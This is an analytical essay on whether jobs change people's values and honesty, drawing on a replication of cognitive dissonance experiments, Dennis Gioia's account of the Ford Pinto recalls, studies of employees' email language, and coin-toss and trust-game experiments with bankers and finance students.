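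### Students who argued for higher fees

In later experiments, researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They asked students to write in favour of something the students opposed, telling some that taking part was voluntary and others just to write. According to dissonance theory, students who felt free to refuse could not blame the experimenter for what they had written, so their opinions should move further towards it. Many studies found this, but their groups often had about 20 people each.

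Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested it with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They adapted a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a student who had freely agreed to write would be more favourable than one from a comparison group about 95% of the time. Two pooled analyses of similar experiments had found a much smaller typical effect, of 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

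At most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. One group wrote arguments for the rise after an experimenter reminded them that the choice was completely theirs, and they signed a form saying so. A second group was told to write arguments for the rise. A third group was free to refuse but wrote about other topics that future committees might consider. Everyone had up to five minutes. Students then rated their agreement with the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Most had answered the same question at least a week earlier.

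| | Argued for the rise, free to refuse | Argued for the rise, on instruction | Wrote about other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreement with the rise, earlier survey | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Agreement with the rise, after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change, people who answered both times | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
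| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The main comparison includes 3,822 students. Vaidis and colleagues excluded, among others, people who had guessed the purpose of the study or did not expect to be at the university the following year. They also excluded one laboratory where too many people had refused or dropped out.

Freedom to refuse made no difference. Students who were free to refuse ended up 0.03 standard deviations less favourable to the fee rise than those who wrote on instruction, with a 95% range from 0.10 less favourable to 0.04 more. Poor experimental technique is unlikely to explain the lack of effect, because several of the laboratories had found the classic effect before and results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

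Freely arguing for the rise made students 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than writing about other topics did. If the scores followed a bell curve, a student from the first group would be more favourable than one from the second about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That effect is small, and the averages make it look even smaller. Agreement rose by half a point even among students who had written about something else. They had started so near the bottom of the scale that chance variation could only raise most of their scores, and they too had read that the university was considering a fee increase. Arguing for higher fees added roughly another half point, but the average student who had done so still disagreed quite strongly afterwards.

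The replication does not rule out the older theory. Students who wrote on instruction rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough for dissonance to arise. Vaidis and colleagues also did not vary pay, so they did not directly test the contrast between $1 and $20. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, which are much more demanding than the replication's five minutes of typing.

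### Why the opinions moved

Both groups that argued for the fee rise felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the group that did not. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception theory, which explains attitude change without such feelings. But if discomfort drove the change, students who felt more of it should have moved further towards the rise. Instead, among those who had freely argued for the rise, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to it. They may have opposed it most firmly to begin with. Students also rated their feelings afterwards, so those whose opinions had moved may have remembered less discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they had not designed the study to examine the role of feelings.

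Self-persuasion is a simpler explanation than dissonance and fits the results equally well. A student who has to think of three arguments for higher fees may find one of them convincing, even without feeling discomfort or being free to refuse the task. Self-persuasion also fits Janis and King's finding about improvised speeches.

In this test, arguing for a view moved people slightly towards it, at least for a few minutes, whether or not they felt free to refuse. A foreman who defends a decision on orders may therefore be just as likely to persuade himself as one who volunteers. Kelman's schoolchildren, by contrast, changed their minds more when they were under less pressure, though those under more pressure may have concentrated on pleasing the experimenter instead of thinking about comic books.

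Earlier researchers usually dropped participants who refused to write the essay or argued the wrong side, sometimes about a fifth of a group. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change, so dropping them makes persuasion look more effective than it is. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and found that leaving them out changed the results little. Similar selection happens in companies when employees who won't defend company decisions resign or never become foremen. A researcher who interviews the remaining foremen may therefore overestimate how much defending those decisions changed their views.

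### From an essay to a job

Writing for five minutes is only weakly comparable to a foreman's job, in which he makes the same arguments many times to people he knows and has to live with the consequences. Small shifts in opinion might add up over the months, or each might fade before the next. The replication measured opinions only once after the essay, so it cannot show which. The foremen's reversal does not settle the question either, because a man who had talked himself into management's view could talk himself out of it again once he was back among workmates who expected him to complain.

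Kelman thought that dissonance researchers had looked at too narrow a case. In their experiments, people act because of an outside push, then change their attitudes to justify what they did. He pointed out that people also act on attitudes they already have and learn from doing so. Someone who admires medicine goes to medical school, and what she finds there may deepen her commitment, complicate it or end it. The pump engineer likewise joined the company because she cared about safety, and nobody had to induce her to say so. If she changes, it may be because she has learned things about pumps and hospitals on the job that she could not have known when she applied.

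Kelman's main example is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977, which Kelman witnessed. Crowds waved Egyptian flags and danced in the street. The share of Israelis who believed that Egypt really wanted peace rose from about 40% before the visit to 90% in an early poll, but slipped back when negotiations ran into trouble. Kelman saw joy and no sign of dissonance. He argued that taking part had made the news of the visit more vivid and personal. But the poll covered the whole public, so it cannot separate the effect of waving a flag from the effect of hearing the news.

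The same difficulty affects the foremen, because a promotion changes what a man has to say, what he knows, whom he eats lunch with and what he stands to lose. To isolate the effect of speaking for management, a researcher could compare new foremen who mostly schedule machines with others who have to defend unpopular decisions every day. If people come to believe what they have to say in their role, the second group's views should move further towards management's, even when both groups see the same figures and earn the same pay.

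## A recall office at Ford and the emails of a technology firm: scripts and language at work

Many employees learn how their office handles familiar situations and which words it uses, and they soon act and talk like their colleagues. This can happen without any change in what they care about. They never face a choice as obvious as that of a foreman who defends a faster assembly line and knows he is taking management's side.

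Dennis Gioia joined Ford in the summer of 1972 with degrees in engineering and business. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War, and in his business classes he had attacked companies as unethical or indifferent to society. He told his astonished friends that he could do more to change business from the inside than by shouting from the outside. A year later he was coordinating Ford's recalls, and he later voted twice against recommending a recall of the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, first published in 1992, Gioia (2013) tries to explain what happened to his values.

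### The recall office

When Gioia took over, Ford had about 100 recall campaigns under way, more than half of them for safety reasons. They ranged from replacing the front wheels of 12 heavy trucks to repairing the power steering pumps of millions of cars. He also read incoming reports of accidents and faults to see which might require a new recall. So many reports looked alike that he sometimes confused one case with another.

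He coped by looking for cues, treating a case as a problem if the fault was frequent or he could trace it directly to a cause. Reports of Pintos "lighting up" in rear-end accidents met neither condition. There were very few, and they described cars that had burned after apparently slow collisions, with no obvious defective part. One report came with photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it without marking it as special.

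Neither cue reflected how bad an accident was, so a fire that killed a whole family counted as one report. The frequency cue was also circular, a weakness Gioia mentions only in passing. Reports may have been scarce because people did not at first suspect a faulty component. If field staff saw a fire as an ordinary accident, they had little reason to report it to the recall office, and the lack of reports then made the fires look ordinary.

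Gioia explains his inaction by the script he had learned for handling reports. In his account, people use scripts to recognise a situation as well as to act in it. They compare new information with a typical case and, if it roughly matches, follow the usual steps. They may fill gaps with what they expect and overlook details that don't fit. The Pinto reports matched the typical case of an ordinary accident, and he had already dismissed hundreds of those.

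The script also left little room for feeling. Early in the job, Gioia sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left somebody at risk. This soon faded, because he thought strong emotion would stop him from making rational decisions. He could have made a moral case for recalling most of the vehicles on his list, but he would have risked a reputation as a "bleeding heart", and Ford could not recall every car with a possible fault and stay in business. He writes that after months of suppressing his feelings, muted emotion became part of the routine for any safety case. Ethics stayed out simply because none of the usual steps called for it.

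He departed from the routine once, after seeing a crumpled, burned car at a depot where Ford inspected damaged vehicles, which some staff called the "Chamber of Horrors". He felt immediate revulsion, and soon afterwards he put the Pinto forward for a departmental review, although the file contained little evidence. His colleagues, who had not shared his experience, wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including him, voted against recommending a recall.

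The office later learned of crash tests Ford had run before the Pinto went on sale. Fuel tanks had ruptured in eight of the 11 cars, and Ford had modified the other three to protect the tank. The staff reconsidered the case and compared the Pinto with rival small cars. They concluded it was "merely the worst of a bad lot", because its rivals' tanks were likely to rupture at speeds not dramatically different. Gioia again voted against a recall.

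Gioia's theory explains the filing better than the votes. He may well have filed the photographs without thinking, but he and his colleagues discussed the case at both reviews, the second time with the crash-test results. Gioia answers that people can think carefully and still rely on categories from a script, such as the idea that a car needs a recall only if it is clearly worse than its rivals. That is reasonable, but it makes the script sound more like a shared standard, which people can hold because they have thought about it and agree. The burned car had already shaken him out of his routine, so his vote with the others was more than a failure to notice.

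### Before, during and after Ford

Gioia prefers to think that his values were genuine but that he had no script for acting on them in a setting like a recall office. He had thought about right and wrong in grand terms, and Ford gave him a specific way to handle one kind of case. He also considers several less flattering explanations. His ideals might have been bluster, he might have feared for his job, or the company might have co-opted him. He denies that he sold out but accepts that the job changed how he understood the issues.

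| Period | His view of the Pinto decision | Evidence for that view |
|---|---|---|
| Before Ford | He would have argued strongly for a recall | His later guess about his younger self |
| At Ford, until 1975 | He saw no strong obligation and no ethical issue | Two votes, and the Pinto he owned |
| First years of teaching the case | He had made the right decision | His own recollection |
| By 1992 | He should have done all he could to get the cars off the road | The article itself |

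Lieberman's foremen also changed their views when they changed jobs, but they lost their new attitudes when they returned to the shop floor. Gioia, however, kept defending the decision for several years after he began teaching business students about it. If his script had depended on working in the recall office, it should have stopped influencing him sooner. He may have defended the decision because it was his own, or because he really agreed with it.

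Gioia's students may also have changed his mind. He taught the case late in each course, when they knew him well, and some were angry to learn how he had voted. A professor could absorb a business school's expectations much as a recall coordinator absorbs Ford's. Gioia partly concedes this when he writes that his reflections may be "personal revisionist history".

He also knew more about the Pinto by 1992. After he left Ford, there were more reports of fires, and in 1978 the federal safety regulator formally declared the car defective. Someone whose values and habits of thought had never changed could still judge the car more harshly after learning this.

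The best evidence of what he believed at the time is that he owned a Pinto throughout and then sold it to his sister. This makes it unlikely that he thought the car was a death trap and kept quiet to please his boss. But it doesn't show that his values stayed the same, and nobody measured them. He writes that the rewards of success in a big company were "unexpectedly seductive" and that his identity became more corporate. In terms of Schwartz's value theory, he may have come to care more about achievement. He was also a scholar of scripts by the time he wrote the article, so he was likely to interpret his own past in terms of them.

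### How dangerous the Pinto was

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz (not the psychologist who devised the ten basic values), disputes the usual story that Ford knowingly sold Pintos that were firetraps because paying for the deaths was cheaper than an $11 repair. Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, recommends the article as the best source on the case. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, Schwartz found far fewer deaths from rear-end explosions than people had alleged. Automobile and American Life (2016), a blog on car history that cites both Schwartz and Gioia, concludes that the Pinto was neither exceptionally safe nor an outlier.

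Gioia repeats part of the usual story about the Pinto, describing a Ford memo that put the cost of a repair at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, valuing each life at $200,000. By his own description, the calculation covered 12.5 million cars and trucks with similar fuel tanks, not just the Pinto. The memo plays no part in his account of the two votes, and his analysis does not depend on it.

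The courts also disagreed about Ford's responsibility. In 1981 a California appeal court held Ford responsible in a Pinto case, and the courts recognised a pattern of callous disregard for public safety, as Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) describe. But an Indiana jury cleared Ford of reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a Pinto fire.

If the Pinto was only slightly worse than its rivals, the reported accidents may have looked ordinary because most of them were. A coordinator who constantly thought about ethics could then have voted as Gioia did, which would weaken his claim that a script kept him from noticing an obvious danger. But the comparison with other small cars was also his office's reason for not acting, and the younger Gioia, who had joined Ford to reform business, might have replied that those cars needed repairs too.

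His account of the recall office holds up whichever view of the car is right. Staff who look only for frequent faults and traceable causes will tend to miss a danger that is rare, severe and hard to explain, however much they care about drivers. An idealist can apply such rules for years and keep her ideals, because the rules never require her to consult them. The account is less convincing as an explanation of both votes, and it can't establish that his values stayed constant.

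If scripts are the cause, companies need to change the routine more than the people. Gioia doubts that codes of ethics do much, because they are too general to become part of any particular script. He suggests training that interrupts a familiar sequence and makes people stop and think. At the pump company, requiring a second review before anyone closes a ticket involving a death would probably protect patients better than a poster about patient care.

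### Ten million emails

Ford's legal office also told staff to say "condition" instead of "problem" in public, even in service bulletins, because "problem" suggested that the company was to blame. An employee who wrote "condition" was following an instruction, so we can't tell from the word what he thought of the car. But newcomers pick up most of a company's language without instructions, by copying the people they deal with.

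Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, measured this in 10.24 million internal emails that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology firm exchanged over five years. For each month, they compared the emails each person sent with those they received. They sorted the words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words, to measure style rather than subject matter. Otherwise, two people fixing the same fault would seem well matched just because they used the same technical terms.

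The measure of fit is high when the mix of words a person sends is close to the mix she receives:

D = ½ × sum of [s × log₂(s ÷ m)] + ½ × sum of [r × log₂(r ÷ m)]

fit = −log(D)

For each category, s is its share of the words she sends, r is its share of the words she receives, and m is the average of s and r. D is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no categories. This invented example uses three categories instead of 64 and takes natural logarithms in the last step.

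| | Sent in first month | Sent in twelfth month | Received in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" and "me" | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| "We" and "us" | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| Swear words | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| D | 0.067 | 0.009 | |
| Fit | 2.7 | 4.7 | |

Over the year, this newcomer has started to say "we" and swear more often. Swearing is a realistic example because it was the most prominent category of language matching at the firm. But her score doesn't measure what she thinks of the company's decisions. She could use almost the same mix of pronouns and swear words in an email urging colleagues to delay a faulty pump as in one urging them to ship it.

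The score can also rise without any effort by the employee, if her colleagues start to write like her or she begins to correspond with different people. In *Alignment at Work*, Doyle, Srivastava and colleagues (2017) addressed the first possibility by measuring how far one person's words influence another's. They also tried to separate internalisation from self-regulation, and found that patterns of alignment in the first six months predicted what later happened to employees, especially dismissal. But an employee can come to use her colleagues' language habitually without adopting their values.

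### People who stayed, quit or lost their jobs

The average newcomer's fit began about 0.3 standard deviations below the firm's average, reached that average by the end of the first year, and then rose more slowly. Rank-and-file employees with high fit had an estimated 48% chance of promotion to manager within three years, 2.7 times the chance for those with low fit. People with low fit had an estimated 46% chance of dismissal within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit.

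Employees leave after different lengths of time, so Srivastava and colleagues expressed each leaver's time at the firm as a fraction, from arrival to departure. They matched each leaver with a randomly chosen colleague who had arrived in the same month and not left. The paths of the three groups looked alike on arrival but then diverged:

- Employees who stayed matched their colleagues' language more and more closely, and ended up above the firm's average.
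- Employees who quit at first adapted just as the stayers did. Their fit peaked about halfway through their time at the firm and then fell below the average.
- Employees whom the firm dismissed had low fit through the first third of their time, and then it fell further. By the end they were about 0.5 standard deviations below the firm's average, lower than a typical newcomer.

Newcomers who began with low fit but adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs than those who began with high fit but adapted slowly.

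Srivastava and colleagues suggest that coworkers never accepted the people whom the firm later dismissed, and that the people who quit had become less attached to the firm. They add that they cannot determine the causes because they can see only behaviour, not the thoughts behind it. A struggling employee may also get stiffer emails from her manager, which would lower her fit even if she wrote as before. Emails about handing over work may explain some of the fall in fit among people who quit, though it began long before most of them would have given notice.

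People who later quit had picked up the firm's linguistic style as fully as people who stayed. If speaking like one's colleagues were a reliable sign of sharing their values, the two groups should have differed from the start. The evidence that they did not differ is weak, however. Each standard deviation of initial fit was associated with a 32% lower risk of quitting. This was not statistically significant, but the analysis included only 56 resignations and could easily have missed a real effect.

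Long-serving staff will also sound alike partly because the firm has dismissed people who never learned to write like their colleagues, as Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model would predict.

Keeping up a style of language that doesn't match one's beliefs can be tiring. Srivastava and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often end the strain by changing what they think and feel, or by leaving. If many people do the former, company language could eventually change values. But employees can also live with the mismatch. At a company that the ethnographer Gideon Kunda called "Tech", employees constantly exchanged cynical remarks, which let them belong to the company while keeping some distance from it. In such a company, an employee who sounds like everyone else might be mocking the company as they do.

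### Sharing the firm's values and reading them

An employee may write like her colleagues because she agrees with them or because she is good at working out what they expect. In *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, Lu, Chatman and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations by combining surveys with emails from a mid-sized technology firm. They measured both value congruence and perceptual congruence, which is how accurately an employee understands the firm's values, whether or not she shares them.

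The pump engineer might care little about beating competitors to market but know that her colleagues care a great deal. She would score low on value congruence and high on perceptual congruence. A new colleague who shares the others' eagerness to be first, but wrongly believes that they put caution ahead of it, would score high on value congruence and low on perceptual congruence.

*The New Analytics of Culture* (Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2020) summarises research at the same company as the earlier email study. Accurate perception of the culture predicted conforming language and better performance at work, but not staying at the company. Sharing the culture's values predicted staying, but neither of the other two outcomes.

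Lu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of fit matter at different moments. In everyday exchanges, people have to coordinate quickly, so it helps to know what others expect. When they consider whether they belong at the company, their own values matter more. On this account, the pump engineer could write perfect release notes and still decide, on reflection, to look for another job.

In an earlier analysis, the team examined which kind of fit changes. A reorganisation at the firm had given employees new people to write to, mostly for reasons outside their control. This made it easier to separate the influence of colleagues from people's tendency to seek out others like themselves. Employees' language and their accuracy in reading the culture both responded to how their colleagues behaved. Colleagues had less influence on value congruence.

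This is the most direct evidence that newcomers can adopt a company's language and learn its values without coming to share them. But the researchers used machine learning to build measures of fit over time from surveys and emails, so they may have missed changes in values that didn't show in what people wrote. Their survey also asked what people believe makes a workplace desirable, which is narrower than Schwartz's values. For example, an engineer could keep preferring a calm, cooperative office while losing interest in patients.

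As with Chatman's auditors, a measure of how well values match can't show which way they are moving. If the engineer and her colleagues all came to care less about patients by the same amount, her value congruence would not change.

### What fluent speech reveals

Fluent company language would be good evidence of changed values only if people whose values had not changed rarely spoke it. The email studies suggest that they often do. Suppose that, in a hypothetical company, the values of 20% of recruits move towards the company's within three years. Of these recruits, 90% become fluent in its language, but so do 80% of the others. The chance that a fluent employee's values have changed is then:

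(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.22

Hearing her speak raises the estimate from 20% to 22%. If only 20% of unchanged recruits became fluent, the estimate would rise to 53%. The strength of her speech as evidence therefore depends heavily on how easily an unchanged recruit can learn to talk the same way, and most newcomers at the technology firm learned within a year.

Speaking differently is not clear evidence of independence either. Corritore and colleagues describe employees whose strong bonds within one close group let them benefit from not fitting in. Trusted colleagues may tolerate an odd way of speaking from someone who agrees with them on everything important.

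A change in how an employee speaks may be more informative than how fluent she is in the company's language, because the people who quit had once spoken like their colleagues and then gradually stopped. But this pattern is an average over dozens of resignations, and Corritore and colleagues strongly advise against using such measures to judge individuals. At least as much caution is needed when an ethics specialist at a technology company starts to describe her work in product terms, since she may only have learned how to get people to listen.

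## Bank employees and the honesty experiments

Employees can learn to talk like their colleagues without adopting their values, so what they do when nobody can check on them may be better evidence of what they care about. Economists have tested how honestly bank employees behave in that situation, because critics blamed the financial scandals of the 2000s and 2010s on the industry's culture. Banks might have made their staff dishonest, or hired people who were already dishonest. Bank employees might also have one standard of honesty at work and another at home. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports an experiment designed to detect this last possibility.

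### Ten coin tosses

The 128 participants worked for a large international bank that the researchers promised not to name. They had spent an average of 11.5 years in banking, and about half were private bankers, asset managers, traders or investment managers. In an online survey, 61 participants answered seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank they worked for and what they did there. The other 67 answered questions about life outside work, such as how much television they watched. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have been about equally honest to begin with.

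Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew before each toss whether heads or tails would win about $20, so anyone willing to lie could claim up to $200. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid out only if a participant's winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from a pilot study.

This method can't show whether an individual lied. An honest person wins seven or more of ten tosses about 17% of the time, so a banker who reports seven wins may be telling the truth. But in a large group, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Sixty-one honest people make 610 tosses and should win about 305. The bankers who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%, or about 355. An honest group would do at least that well roughly once in 30,000 attempts. The bankers who had answered questions about leisure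 reported winning 51.6%, which an honest group would match or beat about one time in five.

The same figures give an estimate of how much people lied. Half of all tosses should lose, so if people lie only in their own favour:

reported wins = 50% + (50% × share of losing tosses reported as wins)

The group that had thought about work reported wins on 58.2% of tosses. Since 58.2% = 50% + (50% × 16.4%), they reported about one losing toss in six as a win. The leisure group did so for an estimated 3% of losing tosses, which is not significantly different from zero, though the data are consistent with anything up to about 12%. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of the people in the work group cheated. Some claimed to have won all ten tosses, while others reported only a few extra wins.

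The researchers repeated the experiment with 133 people who worked in other industries and with 222 students. The students answered questions about either banks or unrelated subjects and could win only about $5 a toss.

| | People | Reported wins after questions about work or banks | Reported wins after other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank employees | 128 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| Employees in other industries | 133 | 55.8% | 59.8% |
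| Students | 222 | 56.4% | 57.9% |

Only the bank employees reported significantly more wins after thinking about work. The students' results are also evidence against the simpler explanation that thinking about money makes anyone more selfish.

The bankers who had thought about work reported about as many wins as the students and the other employees did, so they were not unusually dishonest. The bankers who had thought about leisure stood out as the most honest of the six groups. The result depends heavily on those 67 people, and if they were partly unlucky with their coins, the true effect is smaller. The contrast with employees in other industries (p = 0.013) also arises partly because those employees reported fewer wins after thinking about work.

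### A norm that applies at work

Cohn and colleagues explain the result with an economic theory of identity. A person has several identities, such as banker, parent and citizen, each with its own norms, and tends to follow the norms of whichever identity is on their mind. Questions about the bank would then bring to mind a norm more tolerant of lying. According to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal and other colleagues had similarly found that prison inmates cheated more in a coin-tossing game after a reminder of their criminal past. The theory resembles Kelman's idea of identification, in which a person holds a view only while a particular relationship is on their mind.

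A norm of this kind is different from a lasting change in values. If years in banking had made people dishonest in general, the leisure group should have cheated too, because they had worked in the industry for about as long as the others. No banker took the test twice, so the experiment didn't observe the same person in both frames of mind. But the researchers assigned the groups at random, so the leisure group is a good guide to what the others would have done if asked about television instead.

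If the theory is right, the pump engineer might round a test result in the product's favour at work and fill in her tax return scrupulously that evening. A friend who knew her only outside work would say that she hadn't changed, but the hospital that bought the pump would still be relying on the rounded result. Her employer might be able to get her to apply the stricter standard she already uses elsewhere, without changing her values. Cohn and colleagues suggest ethics reminders when staff make critical decisions, and a professional oath like the one doctors take. According to the University of Zurich's summary of the study (2014), nobody had yet tested whether such an oath works.

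The evidence that a norm caused the cheating is indirect. People follow a norm partly because of what they think they ought to do and partly because of what they expect others to do. The researchers asked another 142 bank employees to predict their peers' reports, and questions about work didn't change the predictions. Such questions also didn't make the bankers in the main experiment keener to be the best at what they do. The remaining explanation is that the questions changed the bankers' sense of what they ought to do, which the study did not measure directly.

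Questions about work did make bankers agree more strongly that "social status is primarily determined by financial success". The average was 4.49 on a seven-point scale in the work group and 3.94 in the leisure group. People who agreed more strongly also tended to report more wins. Cohn and colleagues treat the item as a rough measure of materialistic values. It is very rough, because a person can believe that money determines status and wish that it didn't.

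If the shift is real, it is a problem for studies that measure values before and after people join an employer. Seven questions produced it within minutes, and at 0.37 standard deviations it is slightly larger than the rise in self-enhancement after a month at the Indian engineering company. A recruit who fills in a questionnaire before starting her first job has no job to be reminded of, but answering again at her desk a year later could remind her of it. Her scores could then move towards money and status even if she wants the same things as before when she is at home. Researchers could check for this by having half the employees complete the second questionnaire at work and the other half on holiday.

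### The same test in two commercial banks

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a commercial bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 of one in the Middle East. Questions about work had no significant effect on honesty at either bank.

| | Wins after work questions | Wins after other questions | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
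|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 58.2% | 51.6% | +6.6 (+0.3 to +12.9) |
| Asia-Pacific bank | 54.0% | 53.0% | +1.0 (−1.7 to +3.7) |
| Middle Eastern bank | 56.9% | 54.9% | +2.0 (−3.7 to +7.7) |

The ranges come from the means and standard deviations that Rahwan and colleagues published for all three banks. The effect at the Asia-Pacific bank was almost certainly smaller than 6.6 points, but the Middle Eastern sample was too small to rule out an effect that large. The original estimate was so imprecise that the two sets of results don't clearly conflict. The difference between the original effect and the average effect at the two commercial banks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). All three banks could have the same small effect, which the first study happened to overestimate.

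Employees of the Asia-Pacific bank also reported significantly more wins than a fair coin would produce, whichever questions they had answered. But people in other industries in the same region cheated about as much, so there is no sign that banking was responsible. Agreement with the statement about money and status averaged 4.30 in both groups at this bank, which makes it doubtful that thinking about a bank job generally makes people more materialistic.

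Several details differed from the original experiment. The maximum prize was about $140 instead of $200, and the researchers described the study as one about norms and attitudes, which might have put people on their guard. They compared this kind of description with the original, more misleading kind among 925 online workers in the United States and found no significant difference in cheating. About 30% of the Asia-Pacific employees said they knew of research like this, but the questions made no difference among the others either.

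It is less clear whether the questions brought work to mind in the Middle East. As in the original study, participants filled in missing letters in words, and those thinking about banking should form more banking words. The Asia-Pacific employees did so after the work questions, but the Middle Eastern employees did not. Many of them completed "_ _ oker" as "cooker", the local word for a stove, instead of "broker". The questions may therefore have made them think about work without the word puzzle showing it.

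### Which banks agreed to take part

The most serious objection is to the choice of banks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two, both commercial banks, agreed to take part. The bank in the original study did trading, asset management and investment banking as well as private banking.

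In their reply, which Ritter (2019) describes in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, Cohn and colleagues argued that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to let researchers in after the publicity their study received. The bank they had studied had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices. They concluded that the new results could not show whether the original finding applied to other institutions or countries, and said they had never meant to imply that all banks had a bad culture. Rahwan and colleagues had themselves suggested that only "ethical" banks might have agreed to take part.

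The objection is reasonable, but if the effect exists only in banks with a troubled culture, the original study's main group, drawn from one such bank, is a narrow basis for conclusions about bankers. Cohn and colleagues also tested 80 employees of other banks and found no significant difference from the main group, but with so few people they could easily have missed a real one.

Thinking about work may make people less honest at some banks but not others, or the effect may be small everywhere. Finding out which is true would require a larger study at banks with a record of misconduct, which have the least reason to agree to one. The same problem affects any research that needs an employer's permission, because the employers most likely to change their staff for the worse may also be the most likely to refuse.

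### Frankfurt students before their first jobs

Researchers can avoid asking banks for permission by testing people before any bank has hired them. In *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry*, Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020) tested 265 business and economics students at Goethe University Frankfurt, where about 30% of graduates in these subjects start their careers in finance. In 2013 the students said how far they could imagine working in various industries, then played a trust game for real money.

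In this game, the first player receives €8 and can send any whole number of euros to the second player. The researchers triple the amount, and the second player decides how much of it to send back. A first player who sends all €8 gives the second player €24, and needs a third of it back to break even. The share the second player returns measures trustworthiness, because they don't have to return anything. Each student made decisions for both roles, including how much to return for every amount they might receive.

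Students most interested in finance returned an average of 16.6%, compared with 24.4% for students with little interest in it. More than six years later, the researchers traced most of the students and identified the first permanent jobs of 221 of them. The 75 who had gone into finance had returned an average of 14.8% in 2013, while the 146 who had gone elsewhere had returned 22.7%. At those rates, a first player who sent €8 would have lost money with either group, getting back about €3.55 from the average future finance employee and €5.45 from the average student in the other group. The two groups' scores overlapped a great deal, since the standard deviation within each was about 16 percentage points.

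Finance employers did not screen out the less trustworthy students. Of the 83 students who had been most eager to work in finance, the 46 who got finance jobs had returned 11.7%, and the 37 who ended up elsewhere had returned 20.8%. Gill and colleagues can't say exactly why. Employers might prefer a trait that goes with low trustworthiness, such as a strong interest in pay, or the more trustworthy students might have changed their minds about finance before applying.

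Some students had already done internships in finance by 2013, which could have affected how they played. When Gill and colleagues excluded them, the gap between future finance employees and the rest grew from about 8 percentage points to 12. The gap also remained among students in their first three semesters, who had not yet taken specialised finance courses. The difference existed before the students entered the setting, just as the English business students' values differed from those of psychology students before their courses began.

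The finding may extend beyond this one game and university. The published version of the study, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, reports that students eager to work in finance were also less willing to cooperate. According to the working paper, this evidence came from 515 students in Cologne and Düsseldorf who played a game about contributing to a group. But the finding doesn't seem to apply to every well-paid business career, because the Frankfurt students who went into consulting or auditing were not significantly less trustworthy than those who chose other industries.

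The finding that finance attracts less trustworthy students is compatible with the honesty of the bankers who thought about leisure, because the two games measure different things. Keeping the money in a trust game breaks no rule and involves no lie, whereas reporting tails as heads is a lie and breaks the rules. A person could think it fair to keep whatever the rules allow and still refuse to lie about a coin toss.

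### Years in a bank

None of these studies tracked people's honesty over their careers. The coin-toss experiments compared frames of mind on one day, and Gill and colleagues measured trustworthiness only once, before the students' first permanent jobs. Gill and colleagues' results can show that future finance employees differed at the start, but not whether the gap grew or disappeared once they began work.

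The remaining evidence is indirect. Rahwan and colleagues point out that in the original experiment, bankers with more years in the industry were no more likely than newer ones to report winning tosses. This counts against the idea that people become more dishonest the longer they work in a bank. However, the comparison is between different people, and the least honest bankers may have lost their jobs, or the most honest may have left. It also does not show whether questions about work affect new recruits in the same way as veterans. If they had the same effect on recruits in their first week, the bank could hardly have taught them the norm.

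An earlier paper by Gill, Heinz and Schumacher, *Trust, trustworthiness and selection into the financial industry*, found no evidence that students with more professional experience in finance were less trustworthy. But student jobs and internships are short, and an intern has less to gain than a trader from misleading a client. The 18-month study of new bank staff in India followed people for longer and found that their priorities hardly changed, but it used a questionnaire to measure values and did not measure honesty.

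One small result raises the possibility that a bank's norms still affect people after they leave. In the Asia-Pacific region, Rahwan and colleagues also tested people outside banking, 38 of whom had once worked in it. Among these 38, those who had thought about their current work reported more wins than those who had not (p = 0.040 on a one-sided test). This would be an exception to Lieberman's finding that foremen lost their new attitudes when they left the role. But Rahwan and colleagues say that the comparison, between groups of 16 and 22 people, is too small to support a firm conclusion.

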